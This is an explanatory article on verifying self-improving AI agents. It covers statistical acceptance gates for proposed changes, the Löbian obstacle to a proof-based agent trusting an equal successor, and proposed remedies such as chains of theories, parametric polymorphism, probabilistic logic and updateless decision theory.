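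They demonstrated the method on an image-recognition network. The system trained several copies of the network with different learning rates (which control how much each training step changes the weights) and proposed the best one. In 25,000 random comparisons, the proposed network was right and the old one wrong 3,941 times, and the reverse was true 954 times, so the gate accepted the proposal. The next proposal had looked 0.43 percentage points better during development, but it won only 401 of the new comparisons and lost 405, so the gate rejected it. On separate images, the accepted change raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%, while the rejected one would have added only 0.04 percentage points.

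An ordinary 5% test would have made the same two decisions, so this run shows no benefit from limiting the total risk. The limit also makes the test less likely to accept real improvements. In one simulated setting, Wu and colleagues calculated that the test would accept a real but modest improvement 28.7% of the time at the 5% level, but only 4.6% of the time at the stricter level for a tenth attempt.

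Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, found the same problem in agents built on language models. They compared several gates on two question-answering benchmarks and one coding benchmark, using two models and 30 rounds of proposed changes to the scaffold. One version of the Statistical Gödel Machine gate never accepted a change, and another accepted three across all its runs. This is unsurprising, because with only 200 validation tasks and a total risk of 5% divided equally among 30 attempts, the formula that Lu uses requires an average gain of about 25 percentage points from a single change. The best gate in these experiments gained about that much over all 30 rounds.

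That gate, called TRUST, limits the expected share of harmful changes among those it accepts, instead of the chance of accepting even one.

| Gate | Average final gain (percentage points) | Accepted changes that were not improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any higher score | 23.6 | 45.6% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, stricter version | 0 | None accepted |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, looser version | 2.8 | 0% |
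| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% |

Agents improved almost as much with the simplest gate as with TRUST, even though nearly half the changes it accepted did not help. But their largest drop along the way averaged about 5 points with the simplest gate, compared with 0.05 with TRUST.

TRUST performed much better than its guarantee required. Gao and colleagues configured the guarantee to count a change as harmful only if it lowers the true score by at least 10 points, and to allow up to 30% of accepted changes to be harmful on average. A long series of changes that each lowered the score by 5 points would not violate the guarantee.

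## Why a proof-based agent cannot fully trust an equal successor

A statistical gate can accept a successor that scores well on fresh tests, but a Gödel machine needs a proof, which has to cover situations that neither the machine nor its successor has met. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that such a proof is hard to find even if the successor is an exact copy of its parent. The parent can prove that the copy will act only on valid proofs, but not that the conclusions of those proofs are true. This difficulty is called the *Löbian obstacle*, after the logician Martin Löb.

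### Approving a design without predicting its actions

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. If its programmers could have predicted its moves, they could have played as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains that they therefore had to give up predicting its play to build a machine that played better than they did.

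The programmers still had good reason to expect strong play, because they knew the machine searched through moves and replies for positions that favoured it. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, as people become more confident in a chess program's strength, they become surer that it will win but less sure of its next move. Vinge's principle, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is the general rule that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, an agent cannot predict the exact actions of a more intelligent one.

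An agent must therefore approve a smarter successor without knowing exactly what the successor will observe, compute or do. It has to rely on general statements, such as "every action the successor takes will be safe". This kind of reasoning is called *Vingean reflection*. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) compares a military drone with an AI general. Existing verification methods might show that the drone obeys its rules of engagement, but a general running a whole war has far more freedom to invent strategies that nobody anticipated.

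With unlimited time, a person could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its calculations on paper, as one reader of the Arbital page objected, so the principle applies only to agents with limited time. But a parent that worked through all its successor's calculations would already have done the successor's job, and would gain little by building it. Even a successor no smarter than its parent will act on information that the parent does not have yet.

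MIRI's *New report* says that the standard model of a rational agent, which maximises expected utility, does not reflect Vinge's principle. Researchers at MIRI therefore studied agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors. They did not expect real agents to base all their behaviour on proofs, but thought proofs were the best available formal model of abstract reasoning. Soares and Fallenstein add that people already use formal methods where they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software, and that an AI might do the same before making a dangerous change to itself.

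### The trust premise

Suppose an agent controls the signals on a railway. Every signal is red by default, so trains wait unless the agent acts. The agent turns a signal green only after proving, in a formal theory $T$, that this cannot lead to a collision. It now wants to install a successor that plans routes better but follows the same rule and uses the same theory. The agent doesn't know which trains will run late tomorrow, so it can't check the successor's actions one by one.

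Let $\text{Safe}(a)$ mean "action $a$ leads to no collision", and let $\Box_T A$ mean "$T$ proves $A$". Applied to the railway, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's argument has three lines, each of which covers every action $a$:

1. If the successor takes action $a$, then $\Box_T\,\text{Safe}(a)$.
2. If $\Box_T\,\text{Safe}(a)$, then $\text{Safe}(a)$.
3. Therefore, if the successor takes action $a$, then $\text{Safe}(a)$.

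The parent can establish line 1 by showing from the successor's code that the command to change a signal runs only after a proof checker has accepted a proof in $T$. This is ordinary program verification and does not require predicting any of the successor's actions.

Line 2 is the *trust premise*. The parent needs it only for proofs it has not seen, which will include most of the successor's proofs because of Vinge's principle. The parent already acts on $T$'s theorems, so if it has a proof that turning signal 12 green is safe, it can check each line and reach the same conclusion itself.

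### What a theory can prove about its own proofs

A theory of arithmetic can express facts about its own proofs because any text can be encoded as a number, much as a computer stores a file. "$T$ proves $A$" then becomes a statement about numbers. *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* limits what $T$ can prove about such statements. As the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* puts it, a consistent formal system that includes a certain amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives the proof, which runs roughly as follows:

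1. Gödel constructed a sentence $G$ that is equivalent, in $T$, to "$T$ does not prove $G$".
2. If $T$ proved $G$, it could also check that proof, and so prove "$T$ proves $G$". This contradicts $G$, so $T$ would be inconsistent. A consistent $T$ therefore doesn't prove $G$.
3. $T$ can carry out the reasoning in step 2 itself, so it proves "if $T$ is consistent, then $T$ does not prove $G$".
4. If $T$ could also prove that it is consistent, it would prove "$T$ does not prove $G$", which is equivalent to $G$. By step 2, $T$ would then be inconsistent.

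This rules out a fully general trust premise. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, point out that it would include "if $T$ proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since $T$ can prove that 0 is not 1, it could then prove that it never proves 0 = 1. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including 0 = 1, so $T$ would have proved its own consistency.

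The parent's difficulty is that it needs $T$'s reliability as a step in another proof. This is no reason to suspect that $T$ is inconsistent. A proof of consistency inside $T$ would not be reassuring anyway, because an inconsistent theory can also prove its own consistency.

### Löb's theorem

The railway agent does not need to trust everything that $T$ proves, only its conclusions about signals. Löb's theorem blocks even this narrower kind of trust. It grew out of a question that Leon Henkin asked in 1952, about a sentence equivalent to the statement that $T$ proves it. Henkin wanted to know whether $T$ really does prove such a sentence. Löb showed in 1955 that it does, by proving a more general result. For any statement $A$,

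$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } \Box_T A \rightarrow A, \text{ then } T \text{ proves } A.$$

So $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves $A$, then $A$ is true" only when it can already prove $A$.

The proof resembles a trick argument for the existence of Santa Claus. Let $S$ be the sentence "if $S$ is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose that $S$ is true. Then the condition in $S$ holds, so Santa Claus exists. We have shown that if $S$ is true, Santa Claus exists, which is $S$ itself. So $S$ is true, and Santa Claus exists. The argument does not work in arithmetic, because a theory like $T$ cannot define truth for its own sentences. Löb replaced "is true" with "$T$ proves", which $T$ can define.

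His proof needs three facts, with $\Box$ short for $\Box_T$:

- **Checking:** if $T$ proves $A$, then $T$ proves $\Box A$, because it can check the proof.
- **Joining:** $T$ proves $\Box(A \rightarrow B) \rightarrow (\Box A \rightarrow \Box B)$, because a proof of $A \rightarrow B$ followed by a proof of $A$ gives a proof of $B$.
- **Checking inside $T$:** $T$ proves $\Box A \rightarrow \Box\Box A$, which is the checking fact stated as a theorem of $T$.

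Now assume that $T$ proves $\Box A \rightarrow A$. Each formula below is then a theorem of $T$:

1. $S \leftrightarrow (\Box S \rightarrow A)$. A standard result, the diagonal lemma, provides such a sentence $S$, much as Kleene's theorem provides a program that can use its own text.
2. $\Box\big(S \rightarrow (\Box S \rightarrow A)\big)$, by applying the checking fact to one direction of step 1.
3. $\Box S \rightarrow (\Box\Box S \rightarrow \Box A)$, by using the joining fact twice.
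4. $\Box S \rightarrow \Box A$, because $\Box S$ already implies $\Box\Box S$.
5. $\Box S \rightarrow A$, by the assumption that $\Box A \rightarrow A$.
6. $S$, because step 5 is the right-hand side of step 1.
7. $\Box S$, by applying the checking fact to step 6.
8. $A$, from steps 5 and 7.

The proof uses the assumption only at step 5, to infer $A$ from "$T$ proves $A$". The parent tries to make the same inference when it reasons about its successor.

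In the railway example, let $A$ be "turning signal 12 green at noon tomorrow is safe". $T$ can prove the trust premise for $A$ only if it can already prove $A$. The parent would therefore have to work out in advance whether every action is safe, which Vinge's principle rules out. Designers could instead write a theory with an axiom stating that its own conclusions about safety are true. By Löb's theorem, this theory would prove that every action is safe, including turning two signals green so that trains meet head-on.

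A successor with more axioms is no easier to trust. If $T$ can prove that the successor's theory contains all of $T$, then trusting the successor's conclusions would also mean trusting $T$'s own.

### Why the designers can approve what the agent cannot

Fallenstein and Soares study the obstacle in a simple model. The agent has a *fallback* action for each observation, such as doing nothing. An untrusted component, the *suggester*, can propose a different action along with a proof in $T$ that this action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent takes the suggested action if the proof is valid, and the fallback action otherwise.

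People who believe that $T$ is sound can easily justify this design. Either the agent takes the fallback action, or $T$ proves that its chosen action is at least as good. So the agent never does worse in expectation than its fallback.

Now suppose the agent considers a successor with the same design. It can prove that a certain action will install the successor, that the new fallback is as good as the old one, and that the successor departs from the fallback only when it has a proof in $T$. But it can't finish the designers' argument, because that argument relies on the soundness of $T$.

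If $T$ did contain the trust premise about itself, Löb's theorem would let it prove that every action the successor could take is at least as good as the successor's fallback. For example, if the fallback were to do nothing and one of the alternatives would wreck the railway, $T$ would prove that wrecking the railway is at least as good as doing nothing.

In this model, keeping the same code is also a choice of successor. The obstacle therefore affects even an agent that never edits itself, if it must prove that its later decisions will be good.

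### A chain of weaker successors

An agent can still trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let $T{+}1$ be $T$ with extra axioms stating that whatever $T$ proves is true:

$$\text{for every } n,\quad \Box_T\,\varphi(n) \rightarrow \varphi(n),$$

with one such axiom for each property $\varphi$ that the theory can express. These axioms are about $T$, not $T{+}1$, so Löb's theorem does not cause a contradiction. $T{+}2$ adds the same kind of axioms about $T{+}1$, and so on.

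| Agent | Theory it uses | Strongest theory in the chain that it can trust |
|---|---|---|
| First | $T{+}3$ | $T{+}2$ |
| Second | $T{+}2$ | $T{+}1$ |
| Third | $T{+}1$ | $T$ |
| Fourth | $T$ | None |

After three rewrites, the fourth agent can still run the railway and approve a simple replacement, such as a program with a fixed timetable that it has already proved safe. But it cannot approve a successor that acts on new proofs that the successor finds in $T$. Fallenstein and Soares give a longer example, in which an agent starts seven levels above ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. The argument justifies only seven rewrites for that agent.

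Starting from an infinite level does not remove the limit. The theory $T{+}\omega$ combines the axioms of every finite level, $T{+}1$, $T{+}2$ and so on. An agent using it can trust $T{+}5$ or $T{+}1{,}000{,}000$, but not $T{+}\omega$ itself, so its successor must use a finite level. If the agent chooses level one million, the successor and its descendants can make at most a million more rewrites.

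Mathematicians count beyond $\omega$ with *ordinals*, such as $\omega + 1$, $\omega + 2$ and $\omega + \omega$. An agent that starts at $T{+}\omega{+}\omega$ can step down to a level such as $T{+}\omega{+}50$, then take 50 steps to $T{+}\omega$, but from there it must choose a finite level. Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so every such chain ends.

People who accept a theory can move to successively stronger ones, whereas each successor in the chain above gets a weaker theory. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* describes someone convinced that ZFC is sound who adds an axiom stating that ZFC is consistent, then another stating that the enlarged theory is consistent, and continues through $\omega$ and far beyond.

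*Goodstein sequences* show what can be lost. To build one, write a number as a sum of powers of 2, with any exponents written the same way. Replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Then write the result using powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1, and so on. Starting from 3, which is $2 + 1$, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Every Goodstein sequence eventually reaches 0, although most first grow enormous.

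For any particular starting number, Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of whole numbers, can prove that the sequence stops, but it cannot prove that the sequences stop for all starting numbers. PA+1 can prove this by first proving that PA has a proof for every starting number, then using its extra axioms to conclude that all those proofs are right. If an agent with PA+1 builds a successor with PA, the successor cannot prove that a program for computing these sequences always stops.

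If a machine has a limited life, its designers might get around the finite limit by starting at a very high level. A billion levels would last less than 17 minutes if the machine made a million decisions a second and each counted as a rewrite, but the designers could start at level $10^{100}$. The loss of strength would also be small in the example above, because every level from PA+1 upwards can prove the result about Goodstein sequences. The more serious problem is that this method only lets an agent approve successors with weaker axioms, while a self-improving agent might want to adopt better ones.

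### Bugs, unpredictability and missing proofs

The Löbian obstacle would remain even if the successor had no bugs. Suppose the railway agent has verified every line of the new code and the hardware never fails. The successor will then act only on valid proofs, but the agent still has no proof that their conclusions are true. Bugs are a separate problem, because a faulty proof checker could accept an invalid proof and cause a collision even if $T$ is sound.

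Unpredictable actions create the obstacle only when the parent can't trust the theory behind its successor's proofs. If the parent can't predict what the successor will do, it has to rely on proofs it has not seen. An agent with $T{+}1$ can still approve a successor with $T$, however hard that successor's actions are to predict. Similarly, if a chess program always picks from a correct list of legal moves, we can prove, without predicting any of its moves, that it will never make an illegal one.

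The obstacle also differs from the earlier result that any proof-based gate misses infinitely many real improvements. An engineer might accept those misses if the gate still approved ordinary, well-understood changes. But the Löbian obstacle can block even a successor whose only change is a faster sorting routine, if the parent has to prove that the successor's later decisions will be good.

### Consequences for the Gödel machine

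A Gödel machine compares each rewrite with leaving its program alone, so its fallback, in Fallenstein and Soares' terms, is to remain a Gödel machine. They argue that the obstacle affects both options.

The present machine cannot prove that its own theory is consistent, so if the rewritten machine uses the same theory to check its proofs, the present machine cannot rely on what the new machine will later prove. The present machine could limit itself to successors with weaker theories, but Fallenstein and Soares consider this undesirable.

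The unchanged program would also keep acting on proofs in $T$. If $T$ were inconsistent, the program could prove the target theorem for any rewrite, and might happen to install the best one possible. The machine cannot rule this out from within $T$, so it cannot prove that a proposed rewrite is strictly better than keeping the current program.

In the earlier example with 1,000 hours left, installing rewrite A and keeping the searcher would earn 29,000 points, compared with 28,000 for leaving the program alone. To prove that A is better, the machine has to show that the unchanged program would earn less than 29,000. But if $T$ were inconsistent, that program might immediately install another rewrite that earns 50 points an hour, for a total of 50,000. Even if $T$ is consistent, the machine can't use a general argument to rule this out. It could simulate its own future search, but that might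 take as long as the search itself.

This does not contradict Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem, which describes what follows once the machine has proved a target theorem. Fallenstein and Soares's argument concerns how often the machine could prove one. The argument is short and informal, and it does not cover every environment. One exception is Schmidhuber's example of skipping a long set-up phase to press a lever that always brings the highest reward. Nothing the unchanged program might later prove could make up for the reward lost while waiting, so the machine does not have to trust its later proofs. Such cases are probably rare, because the machine needs to know a limit on how well any later version of itself could do.

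Giving the machine probabilistic axioms does not by itself remove the obstacle, because the machine would still have to prove its target theorem in $T$. Agents that act on probabilities without requiring a proof may fare better. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, though Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve their successors.

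## Proposed solutions to the successor-trust problem and their costs

A chain of successively weaker theories ends because each rewrite uses up one of a limited number of levels. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft described two ways around this limit. Researchers have since moved towards agents that act on probabilities without needing proof.

### An endless chain of theories

The draft's first method uses an infinite list of theories, $T_0, T_1, T_2$ and so on. An agent that reasons with $T_0$ builds a successor that reasons with $T_1$, and each later successor uses the next theory in the list.

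The method relies on a statement that a computer can check for any particular number, but that the theories cannot prove for all numbers. Let $\psi(n)$ be the statement that none of the first $n$ proofs in ZF, a standard set theory, ends in a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, as almost all mathematicians believe, Peano arithmetic can prove $\psi(5)$ or $\psi(1{,}000{,}000)$ by checking the proofs one by one. But it cannot prove that $\psi(n)$ holds for every $n$, because that would prove ZF consistent, and even ZF cannot prove its own consistency.

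Each theory $T_n$ consists of Peano arithmetic and a conditional form of the trust premise, for every property $\varphi$ and number $x$:

$$\psi(n) \rightarrow \big(\Box_{T_{n+1}}\,\varphi(x) \rightarrow \varphi(x)\big).$$

An agent using $T_5$ establishes $\psi(5)$ by checking the first five proofs in ZF. It can then trust whatever a successor proves in $T_6$. That successor checks one more proof and can then trust $T_7$. Löb's theorem does not block this, because no theory in the list contains the trust premise about itself.

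The drawback is that every theory in the list proves that ZF is inconsistent. If we added "ZF is consistent" to $T_0$, the condition $\psi(n)$ would hold at every level, and the enlarged theory could prove that trust continues down the whole list. By an argument like Gödel's, that theory would be inconsistent. $T_0$ therefore proves that ZF is inconsistent, and hence that the chain of trust breaks somewhere. It never proves where, though for any particular number it can prove that the break comes later.

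A false belief about set theory can affect decisions. Suppose someone offers the railway agent a prize, payable when a computer finds a contradiction in ZF. The agent can prove that the prize will eventually arrive, so it might give up something valuable to get it.

Fallenstein later found an endless list of sound theories, in which each theory proves only that the next is consistent. Consistency is enough to trust some conclusions. Suppose the successor proves "this program will never turn two conflicting signals green". If that were false, the program would do so at some step, and the successor's theory could prove this by working through the program up to that step, so the theory would contradict itself. But a false claim that something *will* happen has no such counterexample, because at any step it might still happen later. Agents using these theories can therefore trust their successors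 to avoid something forever, but not to get something done.

### Proving safety for κ steps

The second method, *parametric polymorphism*, is due to Fallenstein and lets every agent in the chain use the same theory. It adds a symbol κ to Peano arithmetic, which stands for a whole number that the theory never specifies. The new theory $T_\kappa$ has an axiom of this form for each property $\varphi$:

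$$\kappa > 0 \rightarrow \big(\Box_{T_\kappa}\,\varphi(\kappa) \rightarrow \varphi(\kappa - 1)\big).$$

If the theory proves a statement about κ, then that statement is true of κ − 1. This is weaker than the trust premise because the conclusion covers one step less than the proof.

Suppose the railway agent acts only if it can prove that there will be no collision for the next κ steps. At step 10, it considers installing a successor that will take over at step 11 and follow the same rule. The successor leaves every signal red if it has no proof, which we can assume is safe. The agent can reason as follows:

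1. Installing the successor causes no collision at step 10. The agent can check this directly.
2. If κ = 0, nothing more is needed, because the goal covers only step 10.
3. If κ > 0, the successor acts only on a proof that there will be no collision from step 11 to step 11 + κ.
4. By the axiom, this is true with κ − 1 in place of κ. There will therefore be no collision from step 11 to step 11 + (κ − 1), which is step 10 + κ.
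5. So there will be no collision from step 10 to step 10 + κ, which is what the agent had to prove.

The axiom loses one step of safety, but the successor also starts one step later, so the two cancel out. The successor can use the same argument about its own successor, so the design tiles.

$T_\kappa$ is also sound, whatever number κ stands for. The new axioms are trivially true when κ is 0. If all the axioms are true when κ is 0, so are all the theorems, which makes the axioms true when κ is 1, and so on. The designers can therefore set κ to any number in the agent's proof and conclude that there will never be a collision.

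The agent cannot draw this conclusion itself. If $T_\kappa$ could prove that κ > 0, the axiom's condition would always be met. $T_\kappa$ would then prove that its own proofs are sound for any statement that does not mention κ, which Gödel's theorem rules out for a consistent theory. The agent can therefore never exclude the possibility that κ is 0 and its successor's proofs guarantee nothing. It installs the successor anyway, because its goal does not extend beyond κ steps.

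This works for goals that set a condition for each step, such as "no collision now", but works badly for a goal such as "repair the worn track at some point before winter". If the agent leaves the repair to a successor that will plan for itself, it has to prove that the successor will make the repair. When κ is 0, it has no basis for that proof. The agent can either make the repair now or build a simple successor whose repair schedule it can verify directly.

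Adding up benefits over time is also difficult. Suppose one plan delivers five parcels today and none later, while another delivers one parcel at each of the next κ steps. The agent cannot prove which plan is better because it does not know whether κ is more than five. Fallenstein developed a stronger version that lets an agent postpone choosing a deadline for a while, but some goals remain hard to express.

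A related method has been implemented in working proof software. A 2015 conference paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, reviewed in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), adds self-reference to HOL, a logic that several proof assistants use, and applies the result to a method called model polymorphism.

### The button that nobody presses

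Fallenstein's restrictions may look excessive, but unrestricted trust in successors can lead an agent to put something off forever. Suppose that someone has to press a button once, at any time. Each agent acts for one step and then hands over to a successor of the same design, without end. An agent leaves the button alone if it can prove that a later agent will press it. With the first endless list of theories, the first agent can reason as follows:

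1. The next agent will either press the button or have a proof that a later agent will.
2. If it has such a proof, the conclusion is true, by the trust premise.
3. Either way, someone will press the button, so there is no need to press it now.

The second agent can reason in the same way about the third, and so on. Every agent proves that some agent will press the button, but none of them does. This is the *procrastination paradox*. No agent meets a contradiction, because a later agent might still press the button. The theories are consistent even though their conclusion that some agent will press the button is false.

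A commenter on the forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* compares the argument to a recursive program with no stopping case. Each agent's belief depends on the next agent's, never on an actual press of the button. If the chain had a last agent, that agent would have no successor to rely on and would have to press the button itself.

Parametric polymorphism avoids the paradox because of the same restriction that made the track repair awkward. An agent that can't rule out κ = 0 can't rely on its successor's proof, so it presses the button at once.

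Another solution is to make distant events matter less. Suppose pressing the button at step $t$ is worth $0.9^t$. Pressing it now is worth 1, while a later press is worth at most 0.9, so the first agent presses it. The post discusses Fallenstein's more general proposal, which requires sufficiently late actions to have only a small effect on utility. One participant doubted that people's values meet this condition. It would mean that a wonderful civilisation that died after some sufficiently long time would be almost as good as one that lasted forever.

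A small risk of breakdown would also be enough in this example. If there is a 0.1% chance that the machine will fail before its successor takes over, waiting gives at most a 99.9% chance of a press, while pressing now makes it certain.

Another participant found the paradox hard to take seriously, because many methods of reasoning fail in infinite situations and real agents are unlikely to face one. The reply was that people see immediately that someone has to press the button, so a theory without that conclusion leaves out part of good reasoning. This seems right as a criticism of the theory, but it does not show that a real agent, with deadlines and hardware that wears out, would procrastinate forever.

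### Agents that are uncertain about themselves

In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz proposed a logic that assigns a probability to every statement, including statements about those probabilities. It satisfies a *reflection principle*. For any statement $A$ and any fractions $a$ and $b$,

$$\text{if } a < P(A) < b, \text{ then } P\big(\text{“}a < P(A) < b\text{”}\big) = 1.$$

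For example, an agent that gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7 is certain that this probability is between 0.69 and 0.71. It can be certain of any range around the true value, however narrow, but the principle does not require it to know the exact value.

This small gap prevents a contradiction. Let $G$ be a sentence equivalent to "the agent gives $G$ a probability below 1". If the agent gave $G$ a probability below 1, the reflection principle would make it certain that it did. But that fact is equivalent to $G$, so the agent would have to give $G$ a probability of 1. The agent must therefore give $G$ a probability of 1 while believing that it gives a slightly lower one, an error smaller than any positive amount.

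The example also shows why Löb's proof does not carry over. That proof needs a theory that can confirm its own proofs, but here the agent is certain of $G$ and gives zero probability to the statement that it is certain of $G$. Armstrong is therefore right that probabilistic reasoners escape the original obstacle, at least for this logic.

However, Christiano's logic does not avoid the procrastination paradox. Neither do *reflective oracles*, which are imaginary devices that answer questions about the output of programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. The forum post gives a short proof for oracles. Let $b_i$ be the probability that agent $i$ or a later agent presses the button. Agent $i$ must press it if $b_{i+1}$ is below 1, and otherwise may either press it or not.

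Suppose some $b_i$ were below 1. Then $b_{i+1}$ would be below 1 too, so agent $i$ would have to press the button, which would make $b_i$ equal to 1. This is a contradiction, so every $b_i$ is 1. But then no agent is required to press the button. The oracle can consistently report that someone is certain to press it, even if nobody does.

Neither method is practical. Demski and colleagues note that no computer could run Christiano's logic. A reflective oracle can also predict the output of any program, so an agent with one could look up its successor's actions, and Vinge's principle would not apply to that agent.

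### Logical induction

*Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, deals directly with limited computing power. It treats probabilities as prices in a market for mathematical statements. A claim that pays \$1 if a certain large number is prime might trade at 20 cents today and 95 cents after more calculation. The method requires only that no trader with a practical strategy can make unlimited profits without risking unlimited losses, so today's prices need not agree with every logical consequence of what is already known.

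These prices can also cover statements about the market itself, and over time they become reliable in many useful ways. Demski and colleagues explain why it has been hard to turn this reliability into a tiling result, even though it might seem enough for an agent to trust its later self, which will have calculated for longer.

One proposal uses *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance. The *counterfactual mugging* problem shows why this helps with self-modification. Omega, a perfect predictor, flips a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for \$10. On tails, Omega pays the agent \$100, but only if the agent would have handed over the \$10 on heads.

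Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth an average of \$45. Once the agent sees heads, paying only loses it \$10, and under most decision theories it should refuse. An agent that follows one of those theories would therefore want to rewrite itself before the flip, so its design does not tile. A UDT agent pays after heads, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

Combining UDT with logical induction creates a problem, because UDT relies on the agent's earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest probabilities can be almost anything. It might assign a 90% probability to a false statement that it would reject after a minute's calculation. An agent that always acted on its earliest probabilities would make no use of anything it worked out later.

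Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own calculations as it should treat flips of a biased coin, using them unless it has a good reason not to. Suppose Omega first shows the agent 100 flips, of which 95 land heads. If Omega's payment depends only on what the agent would do after seeing those flips, the agent should use them and refuse to pay, because paying is worthwhile only if the chance of heads is below 10/11, or about 91%. If the payment instead depends on an average over everything the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the flips and pay. When Demski and colleagues wrote, nobody had worked out how to make an agent treat its own calculations this way.

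Another problem is that UDT needs probabilities for everything the agent might come to believe, but at any time the market has prices for only a limited list of statements. A statement that describes all those prices is much longer than any on the list, so it has no price. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a way to extend the prices to such statements, but his rules still permit an unreasonable market that assigns probability 1 to its prices never changing.

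Martín Soto and Demski constructed a version of UDT for this setting in 2023, but Demski and colleagues write that it was not a very good version and did not lead to a tiling theorem. Eisenstat has obtained a limited tiling result for another decision theory based on logical induction.

### The expected-utility results of 2025

Demski and colleagues therefore ignore limits on computing power and ask when an agent that maximises expected utility would want to modify itself. They describe their results as mathematical sketches. In their model, an agent has a *policy*, which assigns an action to each observation, and some actions change the policy. Each self-modifying action has a counterpart that looks the same but leaves the policy unchanged. For instance, a robot can use a soldering iron to rewire its own circuits, or move the iron in the same way without changing anything.

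Their first theorem concerns UDT 1.1, which chooses the whole policy at once. It assumes *policy fairness*, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on the behaviour it produces. This excludes a world that punishes agents for being written in a particular programming language. Under this assumption, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification. For any such policy, there is an ordinary one that behaves the same way from the start and therefore has the same expected utility.

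This result involves no real trust, because the agent has already decided what it will do in every situation. UDT 1.0 is more realistic. It chooses one action at a time, without knowing exactly what it will choose elsewhere, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a button twice and forgets the first press before making the second. It gets \$10 for pressing green both times, \$5 for red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks the chance that its other press is green is less than one in three, it will press red. An agent like this could gain by rewriting itself to always press green.

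The second theorem rules out these failures with an assumption called *policy coordination*. If another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent must judge each of that policy's actions to be at least as good as its own action in the same situation. Under this assumption and policy fairness, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because the agent's trust in itself comes almost directly from the assumption.

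The third theorem reaches the same conclusion with more reasoning by the agent. It has five assumptions:

- **Limited self-modification.** Each self-modifying action changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and the new response is not itself a self-modification.
- **Fine-grained fairness.** A self-modifying action has the same expected utility as its look-alike together with the response that the modification would have forced.
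- **Faith in joint argmax.** Consider the best pair of actions for two observations. If the agent knows only that its second action will be the one from that pair, it expects to do at least as well as if it knew exactly which action that was.
- **Action coordination.** The agent is certain that the action it would judge best for one observation alone is also the one from the best pair.
- **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know which actions this will produce.

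Suppose the railway agent could rewire itself this morning so that it holds all trains if there is fog tonight. The proof then works as follows:

1. By fine-grained fairness, rewiring is worth the same as pretending to rewire and then holding the trains tonight.
2. That pair of actions is worth no more than the best pair of an ordinary action this morning and any action tonight.
3. By faith in joint argmax, the agent expects to do at least as well if tonight's action is simply described as "the one from the best pair".
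4. By action coordination and knowledge of the decision procedure, that is the action it will choose anyway.
5. So some ordinary action this morning, followed by whatever the agent decides tonight, is at least as good as rewiring.

A fourth theorem has the same conclusion but uses simpler versions of the third and fourth assumptions. One of these simpler assumptions is that the agent's best choice in one situation would never change if it learned its action in another.

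The agent in these proofs respects Vinge's principle in the sense that it doesn't have to predict its later action, but it does have to know how good that action will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and call it almost a violation of the principle. They also call the limits on self-modification "obviously severe". Changing a planning routine would normally affect thousands of responses rather than just one.

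The conclusion is also limited, because an agent that never *strictly* prefers to modify itself may still be indifferent, and could then make the change. The theorems identify conditions under which an agent has no reason to rewrite itself, but a self-improving AI would do so because its current code is too slow or not clever enough. In this model, the agent can choose the best action without using any time or computation, so faster planning code has no value. To cover self-improvement, a theorem would have to show that an agent can adopt better code and still trust the decisions that code will make.

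Demski has nevertheless lost interest in the Löbian approach. Demski thinks probabilistic tiling results can be strong enough without such suspicious-looking solutions, and that proving a system as a whole has certain safety properties is better than proving every action is safe.

### Whether the obstacle matters in practice

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff write in the abstract of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* that technical methods can avoid the Löbian obstacle but only partly address "the underlying puzzles of rational coherence". They did not claim that the obstacle would prevent anyone from building an AI. The practical question is whether an AI could safely make a very large number of changes to itself without solving those puzzles.

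Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning, debated this with Fallenstein on the forum LessWrong. Steinhardt pointed out that people predict their own and each other's behaviour fairly well without formal proofs. Software engineers also routinely prove facts about programs, even though no method works for every program. An AI could do the same by choosing changes that are easy to check.

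For the railway, we could divide the track into sections and list every combination of occupied sections and signal settings. A computer can then follow all possible transitions and confirm that none puts two trains in the same section. This checks what the new signalling program can do, so it does not rely on proofs the program might find later.

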